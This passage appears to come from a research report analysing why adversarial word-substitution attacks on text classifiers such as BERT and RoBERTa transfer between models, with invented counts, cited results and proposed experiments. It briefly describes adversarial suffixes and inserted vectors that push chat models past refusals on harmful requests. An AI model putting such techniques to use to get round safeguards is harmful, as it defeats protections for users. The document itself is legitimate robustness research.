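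The transfer rate is calculated only from texts that fooled the source model. Gu, Jia and colleagues (2023) call it the fooling rate in *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks*. It depends on several things besides the attack, as the following invented counts illustrate.

Suppose an attacker tries to alter 1,000 texts and fools the source model on 500 of them. The target model misclassifies 200 of those 500, a transfer rate of 40%. But it had already misclassified 30 of the 200 before any word changed. Human judges find that the correct label has changed in another 120 of the 500, and 70 of these are among the 200 counted as the target's errors.

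| Invented example | Target errors | Texts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| As first counted | 200 | 500 | 40% |
| Without texts that the target already got wrong | 170 | 470 | 36% |
| Also without texts whose correct label changed | 100 | 350 | 29% |
| Random allowed synonyms in the same positions | 35 | 350 | 10% |
| Remaining errors as a share of all attempts | 100 | 1,000 | 10% |

The fourth row is a control for a weak target. If arbitrary synonyms fool the target on 10% of the same texts, then about 19 points of the 29% depend on the particular words that the attack chose. The last row shows how often an attempt produces a real error in the target. The transfer rate leaves out attempts that failed on the source, so it can be high even when the attack seldom succeeds there.

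A target model's errors on the original texts can considerably inflate the measured transfer rate. The standard BERT classifier in Formento and colleagues' tests misclassified 14% of unaltered film reviews. Yuan and colleagues count every error by the target, including those it already made before the attack. Subtracting the base rate removes some of this excess, because texts the target already misclassified raise both the transfer rate and the base rate, but their tables of raw rates don't include this correction.

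Selection also affects which texts enter the count. With at most 30% of the words changed, PWWS fooled BERT on only 33.2% of AG News items. At that rate, the 1,000 texts attacked would give about 330 successes, not 500, so the transfer experiment probably allowed more changes. Allowing more changes makes successes easier to collect, but it also makes a change in meaning more likely. *A Grey-box Text Attack Framework using Explainable AI* is even more selective. It keeps only texts that fool at least two of its four models, so every text it keeps has already transferred.

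A measure that Gu and colleagues report from work on images deals with weak targets by division. Adapted to text, it is

$$\alpha(x) = \frac{\ell\bigl(f_t(x),\, f_t(x_s)\bigr)}{\ell\bigl(f_t(x),\, f_t(x_t)\bigr)}$$

where $f_t$ is the target's output, $\ell$ measures how much that output changes, $x_s$ is the text altered to fool the source and $x_t$ the text altered to fool the target directly. A value near 1 means that the transferred text moves the target as much as an attack designed for it. Unlike a yes-or-no count, this also registers changes that fall short of an error. It doesn't detect changes in meaning, so it would still need human judgements alongside it.

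### Newer encoders

The pairwise rates above are for models released between 2018 and 2020. ModernBERT, released in December 2024, updates BERT's design and training data and has its own tokenizer. No published study appears to report how often word substitutions transfer between ModernBERT and older masked language models, or between two newer ones. *SEP-Attack*, from 2026, describes transfer attacks on text as underexplored.

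The nearest result measures robustness rather than transfer. *Modeling the Attack* (2025) trained a ModernBERT classifier on original and altered texts to recognise AI-generated writing. When synonyms replaced some of the words, the detector had an AUC of 0.962, which means that it ranked a random AI-generated text above a random human one 96.2% of the time. When several kinds of alteration were mixed together, it caught only 53.3% of the AI-generated texts at a 1% false-alarm rate. To measure transfer, researchers would have to build the altered texts against another model and report ModernBERT's errors on both those texts and the originals.

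## Why word substitutions transfer

When PWWS altered news items to fool one of Yuan and colleagues' 63 classifiers, an average of 35% of the altered items also fooled another. An explanation of transfer has to cover both why models with different embedding tables share these errors and why a larger number of texts fooled only one model. There are four main explanations, and several may apply at once.

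| Explanation | Why both models change their answer | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Shared geometry | Both place words in similar relative positions, so a swap has a similar effect in each | Models with more similar embeddings have higher transfer rates |
| Shared associations | Both learned from similar data to link a word with a label, although the link is accidental | Transfer depends on shared training data, and word counts alone can identify damaging swaps |
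| Rare words | Both saw the attack word too seldom to learn how to treat it | Swaps to common words transfer less |
| Changed meaning | The swap changed the correct answer, so neither model made an error | Better models change their answers more often, and transfer falls when human judges remove such texts |

### The same function in different coordinates

Training starts from random numbers, so the fifth number in a BERT vector has no counterpart in RoBERTa. It may therefore seem odd that a substitution chosen with one model's vectors should work on the other. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, give a simple mathematical model in which this is no obstacle. A network turns an input $x$ into an internal vector $\varphi(x)$ and computes its score as a dot product with a fixed vector $w$:

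$$f(x) = w \cdot \varphi(x)$$

Another network uses the internal vectors $Q^{-1}\varphi(x)$ and the fixed vector $Q^{\top}w$, where $Q$ is any invertible matrix. Its score is

$$\tilde f(x) = (Q^{\top} w) \cdot (Q^{-1}\varphi(x)) = w \cdot \varphi(x) = f(x)$$

The two networks give the same output for every input, including altered ones, so an attack on the input has the same effect on both. But an attack that adds a vector $\delta$ to the internal vector changes one score by $w \cdot \delta$ and the other by $w \cdot (Q\delta)$.

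A two-dimensional example shows the difference. Let $w = (1, 0)$, and let $Q$ be a rotation by 90 degrees. Network A represents some text as (2, 3). Network B represents the same text as (3, −2) and uses the fixed vector (0, −1).

| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Original text | (2, 3), score 2 | (3, −2), score 2 |
| After adding (1, 0) to the internal vector | (3, 3), score 3 | (4, −2), score 2 |
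| After a word swap in the text | (−1, 4), score −1 | (4, 1), score −1 |

The internal step (1, 0) raises A's score by 1 and leaves B's unchanged. The word swap shifts A's vector by (−3, 1) and B's by (1, 3). These two shifts are at right angles, but both scores fall from 2 to −1. If the sign of the score decides the label, the swap changes both labels.

In more dimensions, an internal step loses almost all of its effect when it is moved to a network with different coordinates. Gupta and colleagues take the step that harms one network most and apply it to a copy whose coordinates are randomly rotated. With $H$ coordinates, the average size of the effect on the copy is about $\sqrt{2/(\pi H)}$ of the original. For BERT-base's 768 coordinates this is 2.9%, and the step is as likely to improve the copy's answer as to harm it. By their bound, the chance that the step keeps 20% or more of its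 effect is below one in two million.

Their experiments follow the same pattern. They trained ten copies of an image classifier from different random starting values. Changes to the images worked about as well on new copies as on the attacked ones, or slightly worse, while changes to the internal vectors mostly failed to transfer. They also attacked language models by placing 80 freely chosen vectors before a harmful request. These vectors seldom transferred between independently developed models of the same width but did transfer between 13 versions of one Llama 3 model with different amounts or types of fine-tuning. Those versions still had nearly the same coordinates. Their internal vectors for the same text had an average cosine similarity above 0.9, compared with less than 0.05 for independent models.

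Gupta and colleagues did not test single-word substitutions, so what follows is an inference from their model. A word swap changes the input, and each language model encodes the new word with its own embedding table. The step from the original word's vector to the attack word's vector can therefore point in unrelated directions in the two models and still have the same effect on both. This also holds for attacks such as T-PGD and GBDA, which search among one model's vectors, because they convert the result back into words before trying it on another model.

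The mathematical model assumes that both networks compute the same function. If that were true of real classifiers, every successful substitution would transfer. Real networks also seem to differ by more than a rotation. *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* (2021) altered images so that one network gave them nearly the same internal vector as a chosen target image. A rotation keeps close vectors close, so a second network that differed only by a rotation would also have given the altered image and the target similar vectors. Most of the ordinary networks tested did not, though transfer was good when the attacked network had been made slightly robust to small perturbations.

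### What matching neighbours can and cannot explain

A rotation changes coordinates but preserves distances:

$$\lVert Q^{-1}u - Q^{-1}v \rVert = \lVert u - v \rVert$$

Two models whose embedding tables differ only by a rotation have identical neighbour lists, even if no coordinate matches. Comparing neighbour lists therefore works even for models whose vectors can't be compared directly.

But identical neighbour lists do not guarantee transfer. Suppose two models both place the original word at (0, 0) and a candidate at (1, 0). If one model's score depends only on the first coordinate and the other's only on the second, the swap changes the first model's score by 1 and does not change the other model's score. As with attacks on a single model, the direction of the step matters as well as its length. If the directions that raise the two models' scores most are 60 degrees apart and the scores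 are equally sensitive, a step along one model's direction changes the other model's score half as much as its own, and if they are 90 degrees apart, it does not change the other model's score at all.

Transfer does not require identical neighbour lists either, because $Q$ can also stretch the space. Suppose the original word is at (0, 0), its nearest neighbour is at (1, 0) and another word is at (0, 2). Multiplying every first coordinate by ten and dividing the matching weight by ten gives a second model with the same outputs. The former neighbour is now at (10, 0), so the word at (0, 2) is the closest. Neighbour overlap can indicate that two models treat words alike, but it is neither necessary nor sufficient for transfer.

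### How far models agree on neighbours

*Hyperpolyglot LLMs* (Wen-Yi and Mimno, 2023) compares the input embedding tables of multilingual models from three families. The XLM-R models are multilingual relatives of RoBERTa, so they are close to the models in this report. The mT5 models generate one text from another, and the BLOOM models predict the next token. For each of about 45,000 tokens that the three families share, the paper finds the 100 nearest neighbours by cosine similarity in each model, then counts how many neighbours each pair of models has in common. Two random lists of 100 would share about 0.2 tokens on average.

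| Models | Average shared neighbours out of 100 |
|---|---|
| XLM-R, different sizes | Up to 60 |
| mT5 | 20–30 |
| BLOOM-3B and other models | 15–20 |
| BLOOM-1.1B and other models | 5–10 |

All of these values are far above chance, but they vary greatly. The families also group tokens differently. In the XL-sized XLM-R, the neighbours of "Nike" include "Adidas", "Sony" and "Samsung". In the XL-sized mT5, they include "Adidas" but also "Nike" in Japanese, Arabic and Korean script. The overlap of 60 is for models in one family that share a tokenizer, so it probably overstates the agreement between BERT and RoBERTa, which split words differently and were trained on different amounts of text.

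Wen-Yi and Mimno also measured how well a rotation can align two tables. XLM-R models scored 0.99 out of 1 with each other, and a random table scored at most 0.27. However, the score measures only the single direction that matches best. Anisotropic tables may have one strong common direction, so they could score highly even if most other directions don't match.

In *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025) computed the cosine between every pair of 20,000 tokens in each model, then correlated the results between models of different sizes in the same family. The correlations were high for GPT-2 and low for Gemma 2. Some Llama 3 models use separate tables for reading tokens and for predicting them. Their prediction tables correlated well with those of other Llama models, but their input tables did not. BERT uses one table for both, which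 makes it more like the models with high correlations. However, unlike BERT, all the models tested predict the next token, and each comparison was between models with the same tokenizer.

How closely contextual vectors from different models agree depends on how researchers summarise them. *Situating Sentence Embedders with Nearest Neighbor Overlap* (2019) found the 50 nearest neighbours of a sentence among about eight million others and compared the lists between models. BERT's final vector at [CLS] shared unusually few neighbours with other models, and fine-tuning BERT on textual entailment either lowered the overlap further or left it unchanged. The average of BERT's token vectors shared more. Classifiers usually take the [CLS] vector as input, so high neighbour overlap between two embedding tables may be weak evidence that the vectors that determine the labels are similar.

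*Similarity Analysis of Contextual Word Representation Models* (Wu, Belinkov et al., 2020) found that models with different architectures had rather similar representations but different individual neurons. A change of coordinates would produce this pattern.

### Neighbours agree more than distances

Many comparisons of whole representations use centered kernel alignment (CKA), a score from 0 to 1 that measures how closely the pairwise similarities between inputs in one model match those between the same inputs in another. Rotating one model's vectors does not change the score. But *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that CKA can be high even for unrelated representations. The score expected by chance grows with the number of coordinates per vector relative to the number of inputs. It also rises if researchers compare every layer of one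 model with every layer of the other and report the best match.

Their correction repeatedly shuffles one model's inputs, pairing each with a random input of the other model, and recalculates the score each time. It counts only the part of the real score that exceeds nearly all the shuffled scores. They applied it to 204 pairs of an image model and a language model, using 1,024 image-text pairs. The correction lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45. For the overlap of the ten nearest neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. Chance overlap is only about 1% here, whatever the number of coordinates. As the language models became more capable, they agreed more with the image models on which items were neighbours, but not on how far apart the items were.

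You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, extend this result beyond small neighbourhoods. They connect all items in each model with the set of links that has the shortest total length, then count the links that two models have in common. This overlap also survived the correction and generally rose with capability. They then gave less weight to shared links whose lengths differed:

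$$\text{weight} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lvert \log d_X - \log d_Y \rvert}{\tau}\right)$$

Here $d_X$ and $d_Y$ are the link's rescaled lengths in the two models, and $\tau$ controls how closely they must match. When a closer match was required, agreement between models was weaker and rose less with capability. Some weakening is inevitable because at the moderate setting of $\tau = 0.01$, a 1% difference already reduces a link's weight to 0.37.

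You et al. and Gröger et al. studied images, videos and texts, not single words. If their result also holds for word embeddings, two masked language models could list similar candidates for a word, but a distance threshold set in one model would admit different words in the other.

### Testing similarity as a predictor of transfer

If shared geometry explains transfer, attacks should transfer more between more similar models. *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks* (Klause and Bunzel, 2025) tested this with 20 image classifiers and found no attack for which similarity, measured by CKA, predicted transfer consistently across models. The similarity scores only ranged from 0.32 to 0.57, so a weak relationship would have been hard to detect. The scores were also uncorrected and may partly reflect the networks' size.

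A decision tree given the similarity score and the number of layers in each network predicted the success of some attacks almost exactly. But most of these attacks succeeded 92% to 94% of the time, with a standard deviation of about three percentage points. Predicting the average every time would give a mean squared error of about 0.001, so the close fit is weak evidence that similarity predicts success. The training and test pairs also included the same networks, and the number of layers can help identify a network.

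*Exploring Cross-Stage Adversarial Transferability in Class-Incremental Continual Learning* (2025) studied image models that learned new classes in stages. It created adversarial images by attacking the model at earlier stages, then tested them on the final model. As the attacked stage got closer to the final one, the transfer rate rose, along with CKA and the similarity of the models' parameters. However, later stages also share more training with the final model, so geometry may not be the cause of the higher transfer rate.

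Gupta and colleagues' results for language models are also ambiguous. Their internal attacks worked between fine-tuned versions, where CKA was above 0.99. But CKA also reached 0.99 for some independent pairs, even though the average cosine between their vectors was below 0.05. CKA ignores rotations, so it can be high where an internal attack fails. They also used only 100 texts, far fewer than the number of coordinates in these models, and Gröger and colleagues found that chance raises CKA in this situation.

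Yuan and colleagues found that, among text classifiers, differences in word vectors between the source and target models affected transfer less than differences in tokenizer or architecture. This counts against a simple version of shared geometry, in which substitutions transfer mainly because the models have similar embedding tables. A model's later layers could still compensate for differences in its table. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (Ball, Hasrati and colleagues, 2025) found that adversarial suffixes for chat models transferred more often when they moved the model's internal state further from a direction associated with refusal.

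### Accidental links between words and labels

Yuan and colleagues trained all 63 classifiers on the same texts for each task. If a word occurs mostly under one label by accident, all of them can learn the link. To find such links, Yuan and colleagues used pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often a word $w$ and a label $z$ occur together with what their separate frequencies would suggest. They define it as

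$$\mathrm{PMI}(w,z) = \frac{p(w,z)}{p(w)\,p(z)}$$

although the usual definition takes the logarithm of this ratio. The table shows how PMI changes in four of their replacement rules for film reviews.

| Correct label | Replacement | PMI with "positive" | PMI with "negative" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | toilet → bathroom | 0 → 6.5 | 6.5 → 0 |
| Positive | web → network | 6.5 → 0 | 0 → 6.5 |
| Positive | brilliant → brainy | 6.2 → 0 | 4.1 → 6.5 |
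| Positive | average → mediocre | 5.7 → 2.1 | 5.0 → 6.4 |

The scale of these values is unclear, because they cannot be the plain ratio, which is at most 2 when two labels are equally common. Still, the pattern suggests that "toilet" occurred only in negative training reviews and "bathroom" only in positive ones, though neither word expresses an opinion about a film. By contrast, "mediocre" is harsher than "average", so its link to negative reviews reflects its meaning.

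Rules based only on PMI, which is computed from word counts without a neural network, fooled BERT on 19.7% of AG News items and 45.1% of film reviews. These success rates are 60% of the ensemble rules' rate on news and 77% of their rate on reviews. Some of these successes may come from real changes in meaning, since PMI does not distinguish accidental links from justified ones.

*Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020) generated short phrases that, when added to a text, misled an LSTM trained on the film-review sentences in SST. The same phrases lowered BERT's accuracy by 14% to 51%. They also lowered the accuracy of an LSTM trained on IMDb reviews by 18% to 34%, so transfer does not require the same training texts. But both datasets consist of film reviews and may contain similar accidental links. The attack also adds words instead of replacing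 them.

The main difficulty for this explanation is that transfer varies widely between models trained on the same texts. The transfer rate between individual pairs of Yuan and colleagues' models ranged from 12% to 69% in the examples described earlier, so shared training data cannot be enough. Tokenization and architecture must also affect which links a model learns or how strongly it relies on them. Pre-training may reduce BERT's reliance on accidental links, because it exposes BERT to "toilet" and "bathroom" in many other contexts.

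### Rare words

PWWS, TextFooler and BAE mostly replace common words with words that are rare in the classifier's training data, so two models might fail on the same substitution because neither learned much about the new word. The models might get almost no information from a rare word, so that swapping it in would be like deleting the original word. Both would then fail on texts that depended on the original word, and many different rare words would have the same effect. Alternatively, both models might have learned the same wrong response to a particular rare word.

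Lee and colleagues' results make it unlikely that different models respond in the same way to words they were barely trained on. They described each token as a weighted mixture of its ten nearest neighbours and compared the weights between models. Most tokens had very similar weights, but for some the cosine similarity between models was 0. Lee and colleagues suggest that these may be little-trained tokens such as " SolidGoldMagikarp". Nothing would lead separately trained models to put such tokens in the same place. But most attack words are much more common in pre-training text, so they may behave differently.

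Tests that transferred texts from BERT to RoBERTa give some indirect support to the idea that rarer replacement words help attacks transfer. BERT-Attack, which uses fairly common replacement words, transferred less often than TextFooler and PWWS, which use much rarer ones. But the word frequencies and the transfer rates come from different datasets, and the attacks differ in many other ways. Mozes and colleagues, however, found that successful and unsuccessful attacks lowered word frequency by almost the same amount. They measured success against the original model, so their result does not rule out an effect of word frequency on transfer.

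Rare words also tend to have accidental links with labels. If two labels are equally common, a neutral word that occurs twice in the training texts has a 50% chance of appearing with only one of them. For a neutral word that occurs 20 times, the chance is about two in a million. A model that learns from these counts will treat many neutral rare words as evidence for a label. Comparing rare attack words with common ones therefore cannot by itself separate the rare-word explanation from the explanation based on shared associations.

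### Changed meaning

Hauser and colleagues found that most successful attacks fail to preserve the meaning of the text, so it is hard to dismiss the explanation that substitutions transfer because they change the meaning. But many substitutions change the meaning without changing the correct label, and competent models should all change their answers only if the correct label changes.

The best evidence against changed labels as the main explanation comes from the BERT family. On AG News, texts made against LSTMs fooled other LSTMs 44.8% of the time but fooled BERT-family models only 19.0% of the time. If the substitutions had changed the correct topic, the more accurate BERT-family models should usually have predicted the new topic, which would have been counted as an error. If they always did, at most 19% of these texts had a new correct label, so changed labels could explain less than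 half of the transfer between LSTMs. This limit is approximate because BERT can also miss a real change of topic, and changed labels may account for a much larger share on textual entailment.

### Experiments that would separate the explanations

We can't tell these explanations apart from a single transfer rate, because one substitution can involve a rare word, an accidental link and a change of meaning. One way to separate possible causes is to group pairs of models by what they have in common, as *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) did with detectors. For one attack, transfer depended most on whether both detectors used exactly the same underlying network, while for another, shared pre-training and training data mattered more. The cause of transfer can therefore vary between attacks, even among the same models.

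A similar experiment on text could fine-tune several copies of BERT and RoBERTa on two datasets for the same task, such as IMDb and Yelp reviews. Each pair of classifiers would then share the pre-trained model, the dataset, both or neither. Much higher transfer rates between classifiers with the same dataset would support the explanation based on shared associations. Much higher rates between classifiers with the same pre-trained model would support the one based on shared geometry, although these classifiers would also share a tokenizer, which could contribute to the transfer.

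Researchers could edit the training texts to separate the effect of accidental links from that of rarity. They would choose neutral replacements, such as "bathroom" for "toilet", and control how often the attack word occurs with each label. The wrong label in the table is the one the attacker wants the models to give.

| Attack word in both models' training texts | If shared associations cause transfer | If rarity causes transfer |
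|---|---|---|
| Twice, once with each label | Low | High |
| Twice, both times with the wrong label | Moderate | High |
| 200 times, half with each label | Low | Low |
| 200 times, always with the wrong label | High | Low |

The words and their meanings are the same in all four rows, so the changed-meaning explanation predicts no difference between the rows. The shared-geometry explanation predicts little difference, as long as the extra training does not move the words' embeddings much. The researchers could also plant the link in only one model's training texts. If transfer then disappeared, that would mean transfer requires the link in both models.

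Testing shared geometry requires a measure of whether two models respond alike to the same swaps. Let $\Delta m_s$ be the change that a swap causes in the source model's margin, the correct label's score minus its closest rival's, and let $\Delta m_t$ be the same change in the target. Over a large set of allowed swaps, whether or not they change a label, the researchers would compute the correlation

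$$r = \mathrm{corr}(\Delta m_s, \Delta m_t)$$

Neighbour overlap can be measured without mapping one model's coordinates onto the other's. If it predicted both $r$ and the transfer rate among models with the same tokenizer and training data, shared geometry would have much stronger support. If $r$ predicted transfer but neighbour overlap did not, the models' responses would agree for some other reason. Ten models give 90 ordered pairs, but each model is in 18 of them, so the analysis can't treat the pairs as independent.

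To test whether the substitutions changed a text's meaning, researchers would have human judges label every altered text before running it on the target model. They would then report transfer separately for texts that kept their label and for texts that also kept their meaning. Tasks with more than two labels allow a further check. If the substitutions have turned a sports story into a business story, the judges and both models should all choose "business". But if the judges still choose "sports", a change in the correct label cannot explain the transfer.

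These comparisons need about 1,100 texts in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between transfer rates of 20% and 25% at the usual 5% significance level. Judges may reject most substitutions, so the attacks would have to produce several times that number.
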